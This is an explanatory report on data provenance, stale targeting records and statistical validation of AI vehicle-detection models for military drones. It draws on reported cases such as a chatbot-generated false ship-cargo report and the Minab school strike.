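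Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to record a model's intended use, test results and known limits. The detector's card should state that the model's 75 per cent precision applies where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, and that nobody has tested it for choosing targets.

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that software can search. Programmers already use these lists to find which products contain a faulty piece of shared code. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for datasets and models. The detector's list would include the hash of the model file, any older model that the developer started from, and each batch of photographs with its hash.

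Suppose the developer discovers that a contractor wrongly marked 600 photographs in batch 14. The bill of materials shows that the developer trained versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the detector on that batch, and the drone reports show which labels came from those versions. The brigade can then recheck only those labels.

A card is reliable only if the developer writes it honestly, and it is easy to copy last year's card to this year's model. A tester can check a card in an afternoon by drawing 200 photographs at random and comparing their dates, places and cameras with those on the card.

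NSA also recommends that whoever compiles a dataset attach a hash to every raw item, and that users check the hash on download and discard anything that fails. If a developer permanently crops or flips a picture, the new version should become a separate entry with a note of the change. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can swap the picture behind it. NSA estimates that gaining enough control for an effective attack costs about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A hash exposes the swap, provided the picture was sound when the compiler first listed it.

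Many developers now start from a large model that another company trained. NSA guidance calls for that company to certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. This certification would not cover compromised data the company had failed to detect, and the guidance describes filtering at that scale as best-effort.

### Signed and still false

The drone's report can pass every check described so far even if the vehicle is really a lorry full of drainpipes, or a spoofer is feeding the drone a false position. The NSA quotes the same limitation for content credentials, the signed metadata that some cameras and editing programs attach to pictures. Content credentials give context, but they can't show on their own whether the content is true.

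A human author can also send a false report in good faith. Lillis and Cohen's CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) describes such a case. According to an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

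Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account, which traces the report to an analyst at Special Operations Command. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence from government databases, and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to relying on, and sent the report out.

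The military began to act on the report. Four of CNN's sources said that forces moved to intercept the ship, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report closely only shortly before the operation, and found that a chatbot had produced its conclusion. They called off the boarding and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

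This account comes from sources CNN did not name, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered its questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The sequence of events is better supported than the details, since several sources described the attempt to intercept the ship.

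A provenance record for the central claim, that the cargo was nuclear components, might have held these entries:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Author of the report | An analyst at Special Operations Command |
| Origin of the manifest intelligence | Special Operations Command Pacific |
| Who or what identified the cargo | A chatbot, with its name and version |
| Basis for the identification | The manifest intelligence, open sources and signals intelligence |
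| Who checked it against the manifest | Blank |

The report's author and origin were both genuine, so neither would have raised any doubt. If the analyst had signed the report, the signature would have been valid. A field recording who or what identified the cargo would have exposed the problem. Officials learned this only after aircraft had taken off, but the first commander to open the report would have known it if that field had been at the top.

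The field has to be attached to each claim. A general note that AI helped with the report could mean only that software arranged the headings, and readers will stop noticing such notes once most reports carry them. The blank entry for a check would probably have been the more useful warning, though that entry is also easy to fill in carelessly. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and other officials said that no single set of rules governs how to verify what AI produces.

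A name in that box is therefore weak evidence. A better rule would require the checker to copy in the part of the source that supports the claim, and software could block a report from being released for action while the box is empty. For the ship, the checker would copy the line of the manifest intelligence that names the material. For the drone's vehicle, the checker would attach the photograph, and anyone who opened it might notice the pipes.

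## Keeping reference data current and reconciling conflicting records

A database entry for a walled compound could pass every provenance check and still be out of date, because a valid signature doesn't show whether the enemy has since moved out. Someone has to keep observing the compound, and the software needs a rule for handling new observations that conflict with the record.

### Dates and expiry rules

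A database entry for a compound can have several dates, and the screen may show the wrong one. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a village's name, the software may mark the whole entry "updated today", although the photograph behind it is fourteen months old. Planners need the date of the newest evidence about who uses the compound. The date of the last review is less useful because the reviewer may have looked at the same old photograph, so the entry should identify which photograph the reviewer used.

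An expiry rule sets how long people may use an entry before it must be reviewed again. Suppose 2 per cent of the buildings in a database change hands each year. The chance that an entry is out of date is then about 2.3 per cent fourteen months after its last review and 18 per cent after ten years. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent requires a review roughly every six months. For 10,000 buildings, that means 20,000 reviews a year, which at half an hour each would occupy about six analysts full time. The 2 per cent rate is the least certain figure in this calculation. A team can estimate it by rechecking a few hundred random entries, but a peacetime estimate will be too low once a war starts and armies begin leaving their depots.

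The time between checks on a record should depend on what the record describes and how it is used. A vehicle sighting is out of date within minutes, while a bridge's location stays the same. Buildings on a target list need the most frequent checks.

It takes less work to review an entry only when somebody wants to use it, but thousands of reviews then fall due at once. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites a former senior defence official who said that analysts may not look at a possible target again until commanders consider striking it. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg report, describes two rushes to update old entries. In the mid-2010s some targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to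 update them by hand. From 2017 analysts refreshed several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year.

### When two records disagree

A public map might show a relief agency's clinic where the intelligence database lists a depot. The software must first recognise that both records describe the same place, which can be hard because the map may mark one building and the database the whole compound, with positions 60 metres apart. If the software fails to match them, the conflict goes unnoticed.

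Armed forces usually settle such conflicts by naming one authoritative database as the official record. This gives everybody the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. It is better to compare when somebody observed the place, rather than when somebody typed the entry, and to check the evidence behind each record. If that doesn't settle the matter, a person should decide, as with the patrol's and the analyst's conflicting labels for the vehicle.

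Striking a civilian site by mistake is worse than delaying a strike on a military one, so credible evidence of civilian use should suspend targeting of a site until a person has studied a new image. An enemy could exploit this rule by adding false clinics to public maps, but that would only delay the attacker while a new image is taken and studied.

Software can also look for conflicts by comparing old entries with newer satellite images or public maps. Some targeting experts hope that checking entries against sites such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for human review, according to the Los Angeles Times, and in June 2026 the Pentagon introduced a similar effort that uses AI agents. Image comparison works well for spotting a new wall or gate, but it would probably miss a relief agency that moved into a depot and parked its own lorries in the yard.

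### Warnings that people can dismiss

Suppose 20 of a database's 1,000 records are stale. A check that finds 90 per cent of these flags 18 and misses 2. If staff correct or remove every flagged record, 2 stale records remain. If they override half of the warnings, another 9 remain, for a total of 11.

| Share of stale records the check finds | Share of warnings overridden | Stale records left |
| --- | --- | --- |
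| No check | None | 20 |
| 90 per cent | None | 2 |
| 90 per cent | Half | 11 |
| 99 per cent | Half | About 10 |
| 90 per cent | One in ten | About 4 |

Improving the check from 90 to 99 per cent removes about one more stale record, while cutting overrides to one in ten removes about seven.

People override warnings partly because many are false. If the check also flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound records, it produces 49 false warnings alongside the 18 true ones, so only about 27 per cent of its warnings are right. An officer who has checked ten warnings and found nothing wrong in seven or eight will be tempted to skip the rest.

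Alternatively, the software can block a flagged record from a strike list until somebody attaches newer evidence, and check the date of that evidence so that nobody can attach the old photograph again. Clearing 67 warnings at two hours each takes 134 hours, or a day's work for 17 analysts. An emergency override may still be necessary, but it should require a named officer and a written reason.

For routing, the software should keep the old depot entry on the map with its age beside it, because if the entry were hidden, the drone team's convoy planners might send drivers past a real depot. For targeting, the software should make the entry unusable.

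### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US military's database still listed the building as a Guard facility. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

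Counts of the dead from the school strike in Iran differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Straight Arrow News cites Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children, and Bloomberg's investigation gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other reports, such as *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), give 168 as the total for all the dead.

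Public evidence includes satellite images showing how the site changed and a video, verified by The New York Times (2026), of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base. Nearly everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon's investigator submitted findings in April, but Central Command, which carried out the strike, kept them. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to wait until after the elections. By early December there was no sign of a public release. The Pentagon says the investigation continues. President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, has since said that fault may never be clear.

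The left side of this comparison rests on satellite images and the right side on unnamed officials.

| Date | The site | US records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | The school building is inside the Guard compound | The site is listed as a Guard facility |
| By 2016 or 2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut the building off from the base | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible | No change |
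| 2019 | The changes are still visible | An analyst notes them in a separate tool |
| After 2019 | Dozens of children play in the yard in a December 2025 image | Staff review the building several more times and leave the listing as it was |

The analyst's 2019 remark never reached the commanders, because the tool that held it had no link to the official targeting database. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that at least two systems for recording analysts' remarks on imagery have historically had no such link. Senator Tim Kaine's office complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. A rule that checked only the date of the last review would have accepted this record.

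It is less clear what pictures the reviewers saw. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery that had not been updated in seven years, and The Free Press Journal adds that the imagery did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which clearly shows the pitch. In a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person gave a rival account, saying that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target.

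#### The warnings and the review

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises a July CNN report, which cites three sources. According to the report, both of the Pentagon's targeting databases showed that certain records needed updating before use. A target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, but senior commanders approved some of the targets with flagged records. Two of the sources said the commanders did so to save time, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If that is right, the check for old records worked but commanders overrode it, as in the third row of the illustrative sum.

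Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and didn't finish. They began with mobile targets and sites that threatened US forces, leaving fixed buildings until later, so some records were more than ten years old. This order makes sense for protecting troops but less sense for protecting civilians, because a missile aimed at a launcher that has left may hit an empty field, while one aimed at a building that has changed use hits whoever is inside.

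The review of targets was also short. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for such an assault left less time to finalise them. Staff used the Maven Smart System to do work on target lists in minutes that had once taken hours. US doctrine makes target vetting, an extra check of the intelligence behind each target, optional. One former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a campaign was "unthinkable". Central Command did vet targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, yet the school remained on the list.

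Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve the team. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is not known whether one would have caught the error. The team's members map the civilian surroundings of a target, which at least gives them a reason to look at recent imagery. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes advice from such teams, the use of multiple intelligence sources and confirmation that a target is military as improvements that US forces had made in recent years.

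Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, but one of Cohen's sources said that both could have gone ahead at once. Central Command restricted access to the interviews, though they might have helped officers who were still choosing targets.

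In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times, and the agency's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were spread thin.

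### MIDB and MARS

The authoritative database that still listed the school as a Guard facility is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, runs it. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual data entry. Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still makes it the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists, and a baseline source on installations, forces and population centres. A stale MIDB entry can therefore put a school on the target list and also keep it off the no-strike list.

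GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reported that the database did not meet current needs. In 2018, DIA had begun work on a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), a cloud-based system meant to automate routine work and take in far more data. According to AFCEA, MARS includes modules for infrastructure and for the order of battle, meaning a foreign military's units, their locations and their equipment.

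The completion date for MARS has slipped repeatedly. In late 2023 DIA's director expected first use in spring 2024 and full operation in 2025, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. By October 2024 officials said MARS would be fully operational about a year later than planned, according to Defense One (2024). Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* puts full operation in early 2026, when MIDB was due to retire. In June 2026 both systems were still in use, the full move from MIDB to MARS was years behind schedule, and official targeting data still relied on MIDB.

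Replacing a database this old is hard because so much other software depends on it. OODA Loop counts hundreds of applications, some very old, that need its data, and engineers have to test every link. Until they finish, the old and new systems have to run side by side, which makes it harder to keep records current because a correction made in only one does not reach people using the other. GAO also pointed to the variety of data that MARS must absorb, including signals and text, and found that DIA had not planned well enough how to work with the people who supply and use the intelligence.

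MARS could have helped with part of what went wrong at Minab. A link between the analyst's tool and the target record would have shown every later reviewer the 2019 remark. But if engineers copy an outdated entry into a new database, it gets a new date without being corrected, and by CNN's account MARS already carried warnings that officers disregarded.

### Who answers for the underlying data

Several organisations had a part in the Minab record. DIA supplied the code that marked the building as a military target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency provides satellite imagery, which intelligence officers are supposed to use to verify DIA's older data. Officers at Central Command must check what the agencies send them, and commanders are responsible for the decision to strike. When so many people are responsible for checking, each can assume somebody else has done it, as the planners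 did in 1999.

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on possible targets, but the officials could not explain why. One possible reason is that a map combining more than 150 data sources looks as if the sources have already been checked against each other. According to The Free Press Journal, investigators found that staff were highly confident throughout that the site was a Guard facility.

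Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

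In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error was more likely. By September, they were describing too much reliance on AI. The two accounts are compatible, because software can work exactly as its contract specifies and still contribute to a disaster if its users think it checks something that it doesn't. This supports Palantir's claim about its code, but it doesn't settle whether the company or the Pentagon should have noticed what users believed.

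The law is clearer about the attacker's duty to verify that a target is military, and a contract with a software company doesn't transfer that duty to the company. According to the Los Angeles Times, UN investigators concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm that they were aiming at a military site, and judged this worse than negligence. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

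After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. There is no public information on how many stale records the tools miss, how many false warnings they raise, or whether users can override them. The old assumption that Maven checks for stale data is now partly true, which creates its own risk because staff have a better excuse for not checking themselves.

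The drone team can address stale database entries in its own contract, which should state whether the map software checks the age of entries, what share of stale ones it found in tests, and what it does when it finds one. The intelligence cell should name an officer who is responsible for the compound's entry, and the planners' screen should show that officer's name next to the date of the last photograph.

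## Validating data and models before they are used

The drone team's assurance case requires the detector to find more than 85 per cent of launchers in a test that includes at least 200. That score means little if the developer trained the detector on the same photographs, or if they were all taken at one firing range on one dry afternoon. The team therefore has to check the test photographs before relying on the score.

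### Four datasets, and who may see them

The U.S. Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 on operational testing requires a data management and validation plan covering four sets of data.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Teaching the model; testers may not use it to judge performance in operations | Developer and testers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and choosing its settings | Developer and testers |
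| Test | Finding the trained model's strengths and limits | Developer and testers, so that both measure the same thing |
| Independent test | Judging how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

Testers build the independent test set from existing planning scenarios and include familiar conditions, new conditions and some faulty inputs. The drone's set, for example, might contain a frame taken with a dead strip across the sensor. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data. The requirement that testers withhold "the test datasets" is imprecise, because developers may see one of them, so a contract should name the set that the developer may not see.

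The plan must also document each dataset's pedigree, quality and limits, partly in data cards, and explain how the programme will keep supplying new data. Testers must state which data are real and which are synthetic. They should enlarge the independent set over time until it covers the conditions of use "with statistical significance". The dataset rules don't specify a sample size, so each programme must set its own.

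These procedures concentrate on supervised learning, which covers the drone's detector. They exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until test methods for them mature. A headquarters that wants a language model to summarise its intelligence therefore can't take a test plan from this manual. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and appears to be still in force. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, has entries as late as 10 July 2026 and shows no change to the manual.

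### Checking the labels

A label is one person's judgement of what a photograph shows. To check the labels, the team can draw 300 photographs at random, ask two people to label them without seeing the existing labels, and bring in a third to settle disagreements. The team should also include photographs of vehicles whose identity is already known, such as launchers that the testers parked themselves.

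In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked the labels in a public set of 33,771 images frame by frame. The images, meant for training landmine detectors, came from videos of dummy mines in Italy and the United States. Some visible mines had no label, some boxes stayed in place after the mine had left the picture, and the codes for the two types of mine were swapped in the American part. The researchers then scored the original Italian labels against corrected ones, as if the originals were a detector's output. The original labels matched only 51 per cent of the mines, though loosely drawn boxes account for some of the shortfall.

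Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision, a figure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over many cut-offs and averages the result across object types. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough. When Lekhak and colleagues trained and tested the same detectors on corrected labels, scores on the Italian test images rose by 14.6 to 19.6 points. They also scored the same detections against both sets of labels, without retraining the detectors. The detections averaged 87.5 against the corrected labels and 43.0 against the old ones, so a tester using the old labels would have rejected a good detector.

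Labelling mistakes are harder to catch when the same people label the training photographs and the test set. If one contractor labels lorries full of drainpipes as launchers in both, the detector learns the mistake and the test scores it as correct. Different people should label the two sets.

### Duplicates and leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the data used to develop a model. This happens easily with video, because consecutive frames are almost identical. If software splits the frames of a drone video at random, frame 100 may go into training and frame 101 into the test. The detector can then pass the test by recognising one lorry in one lay-by. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier drone study of landmines in which accuracy was 99.3 per cent on a test set only partly withheld from training and 71.5 per cent on one withheld completely.

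The remedy is to split the data by flight rather than by frame, and preferably also by place and individual vehicle. A hash finds exact copies but misses cropped or brightened pictures, so the team also needs software that ranks pictures by visual similarity and a person to review the closest matches.

Leakage can also come from outside the programme, if the developer starts from another company's model that was trained on some of the test images. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, avoided this by testing public detectors on new military footage that only their European consortium holds.

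Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if the developer learns the score after every attempt. Suppose the developer submits 20 versions of a detector whose true recall is 85 per cent, and each has a 3 per cent chance of finding at least 180 of the 200 launchers by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version would do so would be about 46 per cent. The real chance is lower, because versions of one detector tend to fail on the same pictures, but testers should still limit the number of attempts and replace some photographs between them. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office, warns teams that they will almost certainly split their data wrongly the first time and should save some for later.

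### Terrain, weather, sensors and enemy equipment

The Pentagon's guidebook for developmental testers says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. Testers therefore have to choose which conditions to test, and the component's stated use narrows the choice.

Suppose the team wants to cover four kinds of terrain, four of weather, three cameras and five types of enemy vehicle. Running 300 trials of each of the 240 combinations would take 72,000 trials. The team can instead pick about 20 combinations in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once, so that the detector is tested on every type of vehicle in every kind of weather. The manual includes this approach, combinatorial testing, among its methods. But testers may then miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together,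 such as a netted launcher, fog and the oldest camera.

Recent experiments suggest how much a gap in coverage can reduce a detector's performance. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine families of detector on the corrected Italian images, and every one scored lower on the American scenes. The best detector on the Italian test images, a small model from the YOLO family, scored 90.8, but most YOLO models stayed below about 53 on the American ones. RF-DETR-Large, a slower detector with a different design, scored 88.0 on the Italian images and 79.9 on the American ones, so a buyer who looked only at the Italian scores would probably have picked the wrong family.

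Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of off-the-shelf detectors on footage from a French military site and a test facility in Norway, showing tanks, lorries and people in rain, in snow and behind trees. They made the task easier by counting all vehicles as one class, so mistaking a tank for a van did not count as an error. Even so, the best family scored just under 30. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities raised the scores on aerial views and lowered them on ground views. The researchers conclude that developers still need military data from the intended setting. They can't separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway.

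Scores cannot be compared across these studies because researchers differ in how closely a predicted box must match the labelled one, so the drop in score within each study is more informative.

### Results for each subgroup

A good average can hide a condition in which the detector does badly. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 launchers: 76 of the 80 in the open (95 per cent) and 14 of the 20 under nets (70 per cent). If the enemy starts netting every launcher, recall will drop from 90 to about 70 per cent without any change to the detector.

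Twenty netted launchers are also too few to measure that weakness. If the model finds 14 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent, and narrowing that range to roughly five points either way would take about 320 launchers. Testers therefore need to photograph netted launchers far more often than they appear on the real road, then reweight the overall figure to match the true mix.

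Objects that are not targets should also be divided into subgroups, because an average over all civilian vehicles could hide frequent false alarms on a relief agency's lorries. The team should name its subgroups before the test. If it looks through 30 subgroups afterwards, one or two will probably look bad by chance, and the developer can then dismiss a real weakness as another fluke.

### How much evidence a test gives

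Suppose testers show the detector 300 launchers and it misses none. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. The largest value that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which a clean run of 300 would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the same figure. Detecting all 300 launchers therefore rules out a miss rate much above 1 in 100, but not a rate of 1 in 200.

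The sum assumes that the trials are independent, and frames from one flight are not. They share the light, the road and often the vehicle. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if they are always the same. With n frames in all and m frames from each flight, the number of independent trials they are worth is about:

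n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a test set has 3,000 frames, 300 from each of 10 flights, and the correlation between frames from the same flight is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.5, or 150.5. The 3,000 frames are then equivalent to about 20 independent trials. If the detector misses nothing, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 14 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000 independent trials.

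Longer flights would hardly help, because at this correlation a flight can never be worth more than two independent trials, however many frames the camera takes. Ten frames from each of 165 flights would be worth 300 trials, with barely half as many pictures. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers should estimate the actual value from their own results.

The same arithmetic applies to published tests. Liezenga and colleagues used 3,316 frames from 80 videos, which at a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to about 156 independent trials. Their aerial footage, the part closest to the drone's task, came from only 13 videos and would be equivalent to about 25. A test equivalent to 20 trials would be nearly useless to the drone team, because a detector with a true recall of 85 per cent would find at least 90 per cent of the launchers about two times in five by luck.

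Precision needs a separate sum, because it depends on how rare the target is. Suppose the detector finds 90 per cent of launchers, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else, and looks at 100,000 objects of which one in 1,000 is a launcher:

- It finds 90 of the 100 launchers.
- It raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 other objects.
- Of its 1,089 alarms, 90 are right, or about 8 per cent.

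This many false alarms may be acceptable if an analyst looks at each picture before anybody acts, because the detector has cut the number of objects to check from 100,000 to about 1,100. Striking on the alarm alone would be indefensible. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent, and showing that it had would require testing the detector on about 3,300 independent objects with no false alarms.

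Test sets often hide this problem because their makers fill them with targets. About four in five of the American images in the landmine set contain a mine, a higher share than any real field would have. Testers should measure recall and the false-alarm rate separately, then calculate the precision to expect on the road where the brigade will use the detector.

### The Pentagon's test tools

Programmes can use existing software for some of these checks. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO programme, supplies Python libraries for testing AI models. CDAO's slides describe its first focus as models that classify pictures or detect objects in them, which suits the drone. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, CDAO's guide for programme staff, lists JATIC among the office's test resources.

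| Check | Tool | How it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | RealLabel | Uses a model's outputs to find labels that may be wrong |
| Splitting | Terminus | Divides data into training, validation and test sets without bias across subgroups |
| Coverage | Dataset analysis library | Measures how similar datasets are, and how far one has drifted |
| Weather and sensors | Natural Robustness Toolkit | Alters pictures to imitate realistic operating conditions |
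| Reasons for an answer | XAI Toolkit | Marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the model |

For the pipe lorry, the last tool might show that the detector responds to a row of parallel tubes and ignores the cab. The developer would then know which photographs to collect.

Each tool has limits. If a model has learned to identify lorries carrying pipes as launchers, its outputs will match the wrong labels and RealLabel will not flag them. A picture with artificial fog is only as realistic as the model of the camera and the fog. The programme also covers only AI models, so even perfect results would not reveal a radio link that loses the time of observation.

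JATIC is only partly open. In 2024 CDAO offered access to people with military, government or federally funded research addresses. Some of the tools were already open source. Kitware develops the two toolkits at the bottom of the table, and its page *CDAO JATIC* states that anyone may use and modify both. A British or Ukrainian tester could therefore rerun at least part of an American test.

### Synthetic pictures

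Photographs of camouflaged enemy launchers are scarce because camouflage is meant to hide them, but developers can fill some of the gap with synthetic images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They then used an image-editing model to add branches, nets or multi-spectral covers to the vehicles in copies of those photographs. Multi-spectral covers are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. As a control, they put plain black bars over other copies.

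The table gives the scores on real photographs. In the second and third columns of results, a quarter of the training mix was synthetic.

| Real test photographs | No synthetic pictures | Black bars | Painted camouflage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

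Painted camouflage recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to real camouflage. The black bars recovered 5.8, so nearly half the gain came from teaching the detector to cope with partly hidden vehicles. Painting did not help against multi-spectral covers, which the editing model had probably rarely seen. Training that model further on 14 pairs of pictures raised the score for those covers to 76.5. Adding more synthetic pictures to the mix raised it to 79.8 but lowered the score for camouflage overall. Scores varied by several points between runs.

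The test used 303 pictures from the web, mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and one detector design, so it doesn't show how well detection would work on images from a drone a kilometre up. People also had to discard edited pictures in which the gun barrel had grown or vanished.

The method can also help in new regions. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that generated aerial pictures improved vehicle detectors in unfamiliar areas by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original area alone.

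Using synthetic pictures in the independent test set is riskier, although the U.S. Department of Defense allows it. If one image generator supplies both the training and the test pictures, a detector can score well by learning patterns specific to that generator. A sensible rule would be to base the headline figures only on real photographs and report results on synthetic ones separately, as a search for weaknesses. An edited picture should also stay in the same set, training or test, as its original.

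### Data from Ukraine's war

Combat footage contains much that staged trials leave out, such as smoke, jamming and crews trying not to be seen. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, argue that developing AI on such harsh and variable data makes it more robust. Their example is a drone company whose flight logs record how enemy jamming disrupted the link to the operator.

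In January 2026 Ukraine announced the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian firms can train and validate their algorithms, according to Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). In March it offered allies access to battlefield data for training drone software. The defence minister said the data included millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

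In August, Britain became the first foreign partner with access to the Ukrainian platform Avengers AI Labs, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). The platform has ordinary and infrared pictures of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Up to 12 British firms may train models on 5 million frames but can't take the data out of the platform, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*.

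Even after allowing for similar frames, this is a lot of evidence. If 5 million frames came from 20,000 flights, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames from the same flight, they would be equivalent to up to 40,000 independent trials. But the data may still not fit another army's use. A British brigade in Estonia, for example, might see the same Russian vehicles in snowbound forest and through a different camera. Combat footage is also likely to over-represent flights that survived and vehicles that somebody noticed. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says systems trained on the data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. That figure can't be recall as usually measured, because nobody can count the targets that everyone missed.

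Keeping the data inside the platform protects Ukraine's secrets but complicates validation. A British tester would need permission to recheck a sample of the labels there, and a way to check that the training frames don't overlap with the independent test set. Ukraine could solve this by acting as the trusted agent and keeping a set of data from recent flights that no developer has seen. The published accounts don't make clear whether the agreement allows this.

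Data ownership is also a difficulty. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the Dataroom by June, but that public releases don't give the agreement's data rights or commercial terms. Kot and colleagues warn that armed forces can become dependent on companies that hold their data. In the United States, the government has unlimited rights to a product's technical data only if public money alone paid for its development. Companies say they will invest less if governments can take their data and pass it to competitors.

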